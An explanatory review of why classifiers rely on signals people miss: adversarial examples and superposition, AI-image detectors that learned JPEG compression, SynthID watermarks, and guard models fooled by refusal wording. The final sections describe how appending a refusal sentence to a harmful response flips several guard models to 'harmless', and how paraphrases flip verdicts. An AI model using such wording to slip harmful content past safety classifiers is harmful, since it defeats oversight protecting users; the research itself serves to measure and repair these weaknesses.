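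score = D(original image, altered image) / average D between ordinary images of the two classes

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much the copies' average output differs between two images. For example, suppose D is 0.8 on average between ordinary cats and ordinary dogs. If an attack makes one network call a cat a dog but moves the copies' output by only 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the attack mostly exploited a fault in that network. A score near 1 means that the copies' output changed about as much as it would between a real cat and a real dog.

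Crawford and colleagues tested the idea by repeating the relabelling experiment, and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. When they used non-transferable examples made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to the adversarial images. A network trained with these alterations should rely on features that survive them. Of the ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept their target label. Of the non-transferable images, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to their true label.

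The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, and so look like bugs. Attack strength is the largest change to any pixel value, out of 255 steps.

| Attack strength | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on the robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – | 40.3% |
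| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% | – |

Most of the weakest attacks that succeeded against an ordinary network exploited bugs, while almost all of the attacks at strength 8 changed features of the data. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change. Attacks strong enough to alter predictive features mostly do so, probably because those features shaped the network throughout training. On a set of photographed house numbers, bugs accounted for about a third of successful attacks at strength 3 and 10% at strength 8.

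Different training methods reduce the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training favors network settings where the error stays low when the settings shift slightly. It made bugs rarer, but the smallest change that altered data features stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to about 13 steps. A classifier can therefore become harder to fool with weak attacks without relying less on non-robust features.

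Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the robust dataset, the images that Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. Under an attack of strength 8, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while one trained normally on the robust dataset kept 2.0%. This attack is much stronger than the ones in the 2019 paper, which were limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives a distance of about 1.7.

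Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and took it as a sign that robust features alone can't make a network robust. Training on the robust dataset may give no protection against bugs, but bugs made up less than a tenth of the successful attacks at strength 8, so the network must have gone back to using non-robust features. When the researchers used this network to build another dataset in the same way, the images looked much more like the non-robust dataset than the robust one. They suggest that robust features are themselves made up of many non-robust ones, and that a new network can learn these non-robust features without learning the robust features they form.

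A developer who removes suspicious patterns from training data may have the same problem, because a network trained on the cleaned data can still learn to predict the label from other fragile patterns.

The cut-off of 0.10 is a convenience, since Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to lie between pure bugs and pure features. Because all four copies share a design, a high score could also reflect a fault common to that design rather than a feature of the data. The relabelling results make this unlikely as a general explanation, because a shared fault would not help a new classifier with ordinary photographs. A high score also does not mean that a feature is imperceptible, since an attack at strength 32 may well change things that people can see.

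### Interference inside the network

None of this explains how a network's internal workings make it fragile. One proposal is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal list of numbers. A list of 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents 100 features in it has to let some of them overlap. When it reads off feature j, it gets

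aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from every other feature i, weighted by how much its direction vᵢ overlaps with vⱼ. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by just 0.1 adds a full 1.0 to the target.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features occurred more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

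Researchers can't yet measure superposition directly in a real image network. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a few features at a time. It did this more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which suggests they have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed, so they could not estimate how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

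In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task in which they could calculate the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes. A standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

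They can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input numbers were independent, networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data pushed every network towards the same arrangement.

In image classifiers, the results depended on how many dimensions the last layer had. With ten classes, the correlation between the overlaps and an attack's side effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause.

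Superposition and non-robust features can both be part of the explanation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Fragility would then depend partly on the network, although the feature may still predict the label in the data. Superposition is a weaker explanation for why a classifier trained on relabelled images does well on ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the adversarial changes contain mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this.

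In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts. Elimadi used the same kind of small network but made 30 of the 100 input features strong and 70 weak, as stand-ins for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack.

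The setup makes this result easy to get. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack was large enough to overwhelm any weak feature. The network also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "faint". The experiment shows that adversarial training can drop faint features, but not whether the features real classifiers drop are the ones that predict labels.

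Superposition can occur even when each neuron has a single role, so evidence that most neurons do would not refute it. In the image network that Stevinson and colleagues used, each layer's 1,536 neurons feed into a shared list of 384 numbers. The neurons' 1,536 directions cannot all be at right angles in 384 dimensions, so they could still interfere even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

### What people see in adversarial images

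The evidence so far suggests that many adversarial changes alter features that predict the label. Finding out whether people can perceive those features requires experiments with people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers made the adversarial changes using ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. The changes shifted pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was enough for people to notice.

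To check that the changes did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also showed each type of image with the change turned upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on images with the upside-down change. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered the image towards one of them. They chose the intended animal more than half the time. The bias was significant in quick responses but not in slow ones, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

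Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people more time and asked them to guess a machine's answer. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In the first, participants saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

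Later experiments made the task harder. When participants chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. In another experiment, participants looked at handwritten digits altered by an attack and guessed which digit the network had assigned to each image, with the original digit ruled out. They chose the network's answer more often than chance for 73% of the images.

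These images are easier to interpret than those in the 2019 experiment. The abstract patterns had visible shapes and colours, and some of the altered digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, even with only two options.

A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely from person to person and from image to image. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design.

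Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, asked people to look at adversarial changes without the photographs they were made for. A change made with one network looks like noise, so for each of 200 photographs they averaged 2,700 changes, ten from each of 270 networks, each computed on a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. Outlines of sharks and frogs appeared in the averages. Shown the averaged changes with the contrast enhanced, people picked the right class from a list of 20 for 80.7% of them, compared with 5% for guessing.

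The recognisable parts also caused most of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 32% and 37% when the researchers applied only the part of the change inside the object's outline, and to between 61% and 69% when they applied only the background part.

However, the people in this test were naming the object in the original photograph. These attacks had no target class and worked mainly by weakening the object's own features, so the averaged change looks like a negative of the frog it is meant to hide. The relabelled images needed changes that add features of a different class. Menn and colleagues show examples of that type of attack, such as a Siamese cat that gains orange fur and stripes when the target is "tiger". They found the effect subtler in these attacks, and they chose closely related classes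 because the changes from different networks tend to cancel out when the classes are very different.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that less obvious changes, which an observer might dismiss as a flaw in the image, also influence human perception.

### Guessing correctly and noticing

Most of these experiments force people to choose an answer and measure whether they do better than chance. This test is sensitive enough that people can pass it with only a faint impression of the answer. A score of 74% with two options could mean that people recognised the answer about half of the time and guessed otherwise, or that they had a faint hunch about every image. In either case, they might not have said "bagel" if shown the pattern without labels. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people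 could easily name the classes without some idea of the options.

The 2018 experiments by Elsayed and colleagues also allowed much larger changes, up to 32 steps per value, whereas the CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 experiment changed by a little over two steps per value if the change was spread evenly. The 2018 experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether people could detect the signals in the relabelled images. Work by Menn and colleagues suggests that some adversarial changes would make sense to people if the changes were stronger and less noisy. In those cases people miss the signal because it is too faint, and a developer could make it visible by amplifying it.

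Perception also improves with practice. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants matched labels to images that looked like television static, and did better on the last of eight trials than on the first. Someone who has studied similar examples may recognise a pattern that a new annotator misses.

Finally, people can respond to a signal without noticing it. If a pattern sways annotators in this way, it affects their labels. A reward model that learns the pattern would be reproducing the annotators' judgement accurately, including a part they might reject if someone pointed it out.

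## Detectors of AI-made images that learned file compression

An AI-image detector is a classifier that labels a picture as either a photograph or the output of an image generator. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors trained on GenImage, a standard dataset of photographs and roughly as many pictures from eight generators. It found that some detectors owed part of their accuracy to how the files were saved.

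GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, most compressed at a quality setting of 96 out of 100, while its generated pictures are PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly. Each generator produces square pictures of one fixed size, between 128 and 1,024 pixels a side depending on the generator. The photographs vary in size, but most are around 450 pixels a side. A detector can therefore separate the two classes fairly well by compression and size alone.

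Grommelt and colleagues found a similar split in five other datasets. One dataset's makers had converted its photographs to PNG, but this doesn't remove the clue, because traces of the earlier compression stay in the pixels.

### How JPEG compression marks a picture

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a very fine checkerboard. A coefficient gives the strength of each pattern in the block. To save a picture, the software divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. To open the file, it multiplies each whole number by its step size.

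For example, if the step size is 8 and the coefficient is 13, the division gives about 1.6, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by 8 again gives 16. After compression, every coefficient for this pattern is a multiple of 8, whereas in a picture that has never been compressed it could have any value. Since the software rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks also match slightly less well, which leaves faint edges every eight pixels.

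At quality 96, the steps in the standard table run from 1 to 10, and a pixel typically changes by only a level or two out of 255, which few viewers would notice. But a 448-by-448-pixel picture contains 3,136 blocks, all with the same regularities. An image network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and pools the results, so it can add up evidence far too weak to see in any one block. The weak numbers in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues combined into a reliable signal in the same way.

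Compression also removes some fine texture and sharp edges, which *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes as less noticeable to the human eye. The GenImage detectors shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, which also shrank any block pattern. The detectors may have used the pattern, the missing detail or both.

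### Two tests for compression and one for size

Grommelt and colleagues first tested detectors trained on the original GenImage files on compressed pictures. Even at quality 95, average accuracy was only 53.91%, where guessing would give about 50%. The detectors still almost never mistook a photograph for a generated picture, so this accuracy means they caught only about 8% of the generated ones. The detector trained on pictures from the generator BigGAN caught none.

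Another possible explanation for this result is that compression destroys the traces a generator leaves in its pictures, so that even a detector relying only on those traces would fail. The researchers therefore ran a second test on real photographs, which contain no such traces. They gave uncompressed photographs from another dataset to a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney. The detector recognised 80.45% of the photographs as real. This rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60.

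Compressing a real photograph made the detector more likely to call it real, which is good evidence that the detector used compression as a sign of authenticity. It still classified four in five uncompressed photographs correctly, so it also used other features.

The researchers tested the effect of image size by measuring how often detectors recognised photographs of different dimensions as real. They used detectors trained on files with matching compression, because the original detectors recognised nearly every JPEG photograph whatever its size. The BigGAN detector, trained on generated pictures 128 pixels wide, made most of its mistakes on very small photographs. The Midjourney detector, trained on pictures 1,024 pixels wide, did worse on large ones.

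People can easily look up a picture's dimensions, so size is an unendorsed signal rather than an imperceptible one. However, the detectors probably rely on size indirectly, through traces of resizing that viewers would struggle to see. Shrinking a 450-pixel photograph to 224 pixels blends more of the original pixels into each new pixel than shrinking a 256-pixel generated picture to the same size, so it leaves different traces.

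### Matching compression and size

Grommelt and colleagues then built training sets without these differences. To match compression, they kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures to the same quality. To match size, they used the three generators that produce 512-pixel pictures and chose photographs between 450 and 550 pixels a side. They also balanced the subjects of the pictures. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

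| Test | Original training files | Matched training files |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, test pictures compressed at quality 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| ResNet-50, test pictures compressed at quality 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| ResNet-50, test pictures compressed at quality 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |
| ResNet-50, average across generators | 71.68% | 82.74% |
| Swin-T, average across generators | 74.09% | 85.83% |

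The first three rows are for training files matched in compression only, and the last two are for files matched in both compression and size. Swin-T is a newer type of image network. In the last two rows, the training data included pictures from only one of the eight generators, so the averages mostly reflect performance on unfamiliar generators. The matched detectors did about 11 percentage points better with less than a quarter of the training data.

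Matching compression alone helped detectors only slightly with images from unfamiliar generators. The researchers had expected it to hurt, because all eight generators' images shared the PNG clue and a detector could have used it on all of them. They suggest that without the clue, a detector has to learn the traces that generation leaves. They also suggest that the original detectors may have been distinguishing real compression marks from imitations, since some generators learn from JPEG photographs and imitate their compression marks. These imitations may differ between generators.

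Matching sometimes lowered accuracy. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images had seemed to do very well on images from another generator, Wukong, but their accuracy fell by about 7 points after matching. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, and some of the detectors' apparent success on a new generator had come from that shared size.

The matched ResNet-50 still does poorly on heavily compressed test pictures, scoring 55.07% at quality 60. Compression at that level probably destroys many of the traces a detector needs.

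### The same clue in test data

A dataset with this flaw can also mislead researchers whose detectors never trained on it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors that don't learn from labelled pictures. On GenImage, one appeared to improve when the researchers compressed the pictures heavily. Correcting the difference in file formats changed the apparent effect of compression on the detectors, but not which detectors did best.

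Other test sets have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes one in which all the real faces share one JPEG step-size table and all the generated faces share another. Software could sort them perfectly by reading the table at the start of each file, without looking at the pixels. One detector scored 0.9961 on this set, where 1 means that it ranks every generated picture as more suspicious than every real one. The researchers could not say how much of that score came from traces of generation and how much from compression.

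### Pairing each photograph with a generated copy

Real and generated images matched by compression and size can still differ in other ways, such as subject matter. One remedy is to generate counterparts for each photograph. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses captions to do this, so that each real picture and its counterparts show the same kind of scene. A plain ResNet-50 scored 0.80 at telling real from generated on the dataset's 96,000 pictures.

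Chen and colleagues make much more closely matched pairs by passing a photograph through an autoencoder, the part of many image generators that compresses a picture into a code and then rebuilds the picture from it. The copy looks the same as the photograph and has the same size, but it contains traces of the generator.

Earlier researchers had trained detectors on copies like these, and Chen and colleagues found that the effects of compression still distinguished the copies from the originals. JPEG had removed some fine detail from the photographs, and the autoencoder put fine detail back, so the copies had more than the originals. A detector called SAFE flagged 93% of the copies as generated, although they looked identical to the photographs. When the researchers removed a little of the finest detail from the copies, SAFE's detection rate fell sharply.

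They therefore added two steps. They replace the finest wave patterns in each copy with those of the original photograph, and then blend the two pictures:

training copy = r × photograph + (1 − r) × adjusted copy

The share r varies at random from copy to copy. The test used GenImage with its generated pictures compressed at quality 96. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on generated pictures, so guessing gives 50%. Six detectors trained without matched pairs scored between 50% and 74%. A detector trained on plain autoencoder copies scored 86.2%, and one trained on the adjusted copies scored 95.5%.

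SAFE detected only 0.5% of the adjusted copies in a test set. This result is less informative than it looks because Chen and colleagues built the set with their own method. Replacing the finest patterns may also remove real traces of generation along with the compression clue.

Paired training can introduce its own shortcut. If one tool makes all the copies, a detector may learn that tool's traces, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. The detector that Chen and colleagues trained scored 90.0% on pictures from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step and often contain a similar autoencoder. It scored 72.5% on pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators.

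Li and colleagues made a second set of copies by shrinking photographs and having a different kind of network restore them. Training one detector on both sets didn't reliably combine their strengths, so they trained a separate detector on each set and a third component to merge the results. This raised the scores to 92.2% and 89.8%. But Chen and colleagues' method reached 92.5% and 89.2% when Li and colleagues gave it a newer underlying network. A stronger network can therefore make up for much of the narrowness of the training pairs.

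Li and colleagues also compared detectors on eleven collections of test pictures. The six trained without matched pairs averaged between 46% and 62%, while the best new model averaged 96.1%. It scored between 92% and 96% on three collections of internet pictures, which people save and share in many different ways. It scored about 94% on pictures from FLUX and Imagen 3, though newer generators have appeared since.

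The remaining accuracy may still depend on such clues. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can learn unknown shortcuts even after researchers remove the known ones. However, good results on varied internet pictures make it less likely that detectors rely on a simple file-format clue.

### Watermarks that people are not meant to see

Some detectors read an imperceptible signal on purpose. SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind, adds an invisible watermark to generated pictures. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two networks that work together. An encoder f alters a picture x slightly, and a decoder g decides whether a picture carries the mark. In its simplest form, training looks for the pair that minimises

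E[ loss(g(f(x)), marked) + loss(g(x), unmarked) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different two pictures look to people, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The same picture appears in both terms, once with the mark and once without, so the decoder can only tell the classes apart by the mark, not by subject, size or file format. Training also applies everyday edits such as cropping and compression to both versions, so the decoder learns to find marks that survive them.

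Gowal and colleagues tested whether people could see watermarks in images, but Grommelt and colleagues did no such test for compression. During development, team members compared watermarked and unmarked versions of an image side by side, and the goal was for them to pick the watermarked one about half the time, as they would by guessing. Outside raters looked for flaws in one version at a time. Of the watermarking methods compared, a version of SynthID offered to partner companies added the fewest visible flaws.

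This version detected 99.98% of marked pictures after 30 kinds of everyday edit, with a threshold set to falsely flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. With every edit at its harshest setting, it detected 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google opened a public website for checking files in October 2026. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A positive result is strong evidence that one of their AI tools made or edited the file, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that AI was not used, because the image may come from a generator that adds no mark, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark.

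According to the law firm Slaughter and May, European Union rules require providers of AI systems to make certain AI-generated content detectable by machines. The rules don't require a mark that people can see.

### Whether invisibility is the fault

JPEG compression and watermarks such as SynthID both leave regular patterns that viewers miss, but only the watermark is dependably linked to a picture's origin, because a company adds it when its tool makes or edits the picture. Compression marks were linked to real photographs because of how researchers had collected their files. Saving a generated picture as a JPEG breaks that link, and this happens constantly online.

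Picture size supports the same conclusion. People can check a picture's dimensions, yet the detectors that relied on size made the same kind of mistake as those that relied on compression. When Grommelt and colleagues removed both clues, the detectors improved without switching to signals that people can see. The detectors presumably relied more on faint traces of generation, which most viewers would also miss.

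The link between a watermark and an image's origin can fail too. Gowal and colleagues expect attackers to try to remove marks from generated pictures or forge them on real ones, and regard perfect security as impossible. Dependability is therefore a matter of degree. It varies with who has a reason to break the link and how hard that is, and the original GenImage detectors took no skill to defeat.

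Invisibility still matters because it makes a bad signal harder to find. GenImage's makers would have noticed at once if every photograph had a red border, but they could look through thousands of pictures without noticing the compression. Someone whose photograph a detector wrongly flags also can't see the problem, so they have nothing in the picture to point to in an appeal.

Relying on invisible signals is also easier to justify in these detectors than in a guard model. The detectors judge how a picture was made, and an invisible trace can be the best evidence of that. A guard model judges whether a message is dangerous, which depends mostly on the message's content, and dangerous messages have no watermark to detect. If a hidden pattern predicts danger in the training data, there would need to be some other reason for it to predict danger elsewhere.

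## Guard models that treat refusal wording as a sign of safety

When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, its response is usually harmless, so a guard model can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. But a response can contain both a refusal and the dangerous information. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in two training datasets and nine guard models.

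### Refusals in the training data

One of the datasets, WildGuardMix, is WildGuard's training set. The other, GR-Train, belongs to GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Both record whether each response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Feng and colleagues counted the combinations among responses to harmful prompts:

| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
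|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

The imbalance comes from how developers collect such data. They often get the harmless responses from chatbots with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful ones from models without that training. Neither source produces many responses that combine a refusal with harmful content.

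A classifier that ignored the content and called every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Checking the content would improve accuracy on the responses that don't refuse, but not on the refusals in WildGuardMix, because all 10,651 are labeled harmless. Each of them makes the model slightly more likely to answer "harmless" when it encounters refusal wording, and no example has the opposite effect. In GR-Train, 114 of the 19,750 refusals (0.58%) have the opposite effect because they are labeled harmful.

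Refusal wording is a legitimate signal for another of WildGuard's tasks, detecting whether a response is a refusal. It is an unendorsed signal only when the model uses it to judge harm.

### Adding refusal wording to harmful responses

To measure the dependence, Feng and colleagues took responses that the test data label as harmful and added a short refusal to each, leaving the original text intact. They tried three refusals and calculated

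flip rate = harmful responses that at least one refusal changes from "harmful" to "harmless" / all harmful responses

Adding any sentence might change a verdict, so they repeated the test with three sentences that contain no refusal. The table shows the results for the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Harmful responses caught before the edit | Flipped by refusal wording | Flipped by neutral text |
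|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard-8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

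The flip rate is a share of all harmful responses, including those the guard model had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.38% of the harmful responses before the edit, so a flip rate of 37.72% means the edit made it miss more than half of those it had caught. Neutral text flipped only two responses.

For the two Nemotron models, refusal wording had little more effect than neutral text. Their training data come from Aegis2, a dataset that includes 5,200 synthetic harmless responses. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation. A model trained on them has to recognise many harmless responses that contain no plain refusal, so refusal wording is a less useful sign of safety.

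This ordering fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut, but doesn't prove it. The guard models also differ in their base models and the rest of their training, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain any of them on balanced data. They also counted refusals only in WildGuardMix and GR-Train, so the link between refusals and harmless labels may be nearly as strong in Aegis2. The makers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have not disclosed how refusals and labels are related in their training data.

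WildGuard seems to respond to the refusal as a whole more than to any one word. A fragment of one refusal sentence flipped its verdict on 4.63% of the responses, while the complete sentence flipped it on 21.35%. The part of the sentence that expresses no refusal didn't flip any verdicts.

Five of the models also classify whether a response is a refusal. When the added wording flipped a model's harm verdict, the refusal verdict flipped too only 18.6% to 65.5% of the time, depending on the model. In many cases, the response was still labeled as complying with the request but no longer as harmful. This suggests that the wording doesn't work only by making a model mistake the whole response for a refusal.

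### Model size and other judges

The smaller version of a guard model usually depended more on refusal wording. Feng and colleagues compared two sizes in each of three model families, and the smaller version's flip rate, averaged over all test conditions, was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher.

Size doesn't protect general-purpose language models as reliably. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven of them which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except for an apology added to one, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the response with the apology. Llama 3 also favoured it, more strongly at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Command R mostly chose the response without the apology. These models don't need training on guard data to judge safety, so the counts in WildGuardMix can't directly explain their preferences.

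Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also explain why ordinary testing can miss the problem. If 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. In their results, judges that agreed with people more often were not necessarily harder to sway.

A separate experiment supports the finding on refusals. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added refusal wording to 300 harmful responses. They also had each judge score the same text three times to measure how often it gave inconsistent verdicts. The wording flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the unaltered responses. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model from OpenAI, the wording flipped 0.3% of correct verdicts, less than the model's 1.5% inconsistency rate.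 The added text did more than refuse, so the refusal may not account for the whole effect.

GPT-4o-mini's original instructions already included a warning that a response can refuse and still be harmful. When Zhou and colleagues replaced them with a shorter prompt to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the share of flipped verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Changing the instructions can therefore remove most of the dependence on refusal wording in a judge that follows a prompt, but this isn't an option for a guard model that takes no written policy.

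### Switching off part of the network

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from trained guard models by disabling the parts of the network responsible for it. They added an on–off switch to every attention head, which carries information from one word to another, and to every neuron, which processes the information at each word. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

They then searched for the best switch settings using up to 300 cases in which refusal wording had flipped a correct verdict, along with 150 ordinary responses. For most of the models, the search minimised

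10 × error(chosen settings, original verdicts) + error(opposite settings, flipped verdicts) + 10 × share of components switched off

The first term keeps the guard model working normally on ordinary responses. For the second, the researchers reverse every switch and check whether the resulting network reproduces the mistaken verdicts, which helps gather the components behind the shortcut into the group to be switched off. The last term keeps that group small. For GuardReasoner, they also included cases in the first term where the model had reached the right verdict despite the refusal wording.

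The repair disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the model. Across seven guard models, excluding the two Nemotron models, the average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, but GuardReasoner-1B's fell only to 11.70%. The repair also lowered the average on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the search, from 17.00% to 4.00%.

The models recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. This suggests that recognising a refusal and treating it as a sign of safety depend on partly different components.

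Some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards calling responses harmful. After the repair, Llama Guard 3-1B caught 77.30% of harmful responses, up from 64.18%. But its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, fell slightly, which implies that the second share dropped from about 70% to 56%. A model more inclined to call responses harmful is harder to switch to a verdict of safe with any added text, even if it still treats refusal wording as a sign of safety.

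A low flip rate can be a sign of damage to the guard model. When the researchers limited the search to switching off neurons, WildGuard's flip rate fell to zero, but the model then caught only 30.14% of harmful responses, so it had fewer correct verdicts left to flip.

### Verdicts that change under paraphrase

Refusal wording is one of many signals a guard model might pick up from how a response is written. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how much guard models depend on wording in general. They had a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase responses and discard the paraphrases that changed the meaning. They checked whether six guard models gave each response and its paraphrases the same verdict.

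Each guard model gives a response a safety score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as safe. The *label flip rate* is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three groups of responses: confidently unsafe (original score up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or higher).

Paraphrasing changed the verdict on fewer than 1% of the responses confidently rated safe, but on 36% to 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. Several rates in the unsafe group are round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the group contained few responses. Even so, these flips are worrying because they turn detected harms into missed ones.

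The researchers also wrote a set of refusals by hand and had the guard models score them as responses to various prompts. If a model recognised refusals by their meaning, they should all have scored about the same. With Llama Guard 3-8B, every wording averaged above 0.95, but on some prompts the scores of two refusals differed by more than 0.9. A guard model can therefore rely on refusal wording in general and also score particular refusals differently.

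The paraphrases are a weak point of this evidence, because some of the flips may be correct responses to a change in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the Qwen model on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 6.5% of the very similar pairs. In one example, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a higher safety score is reasonable.

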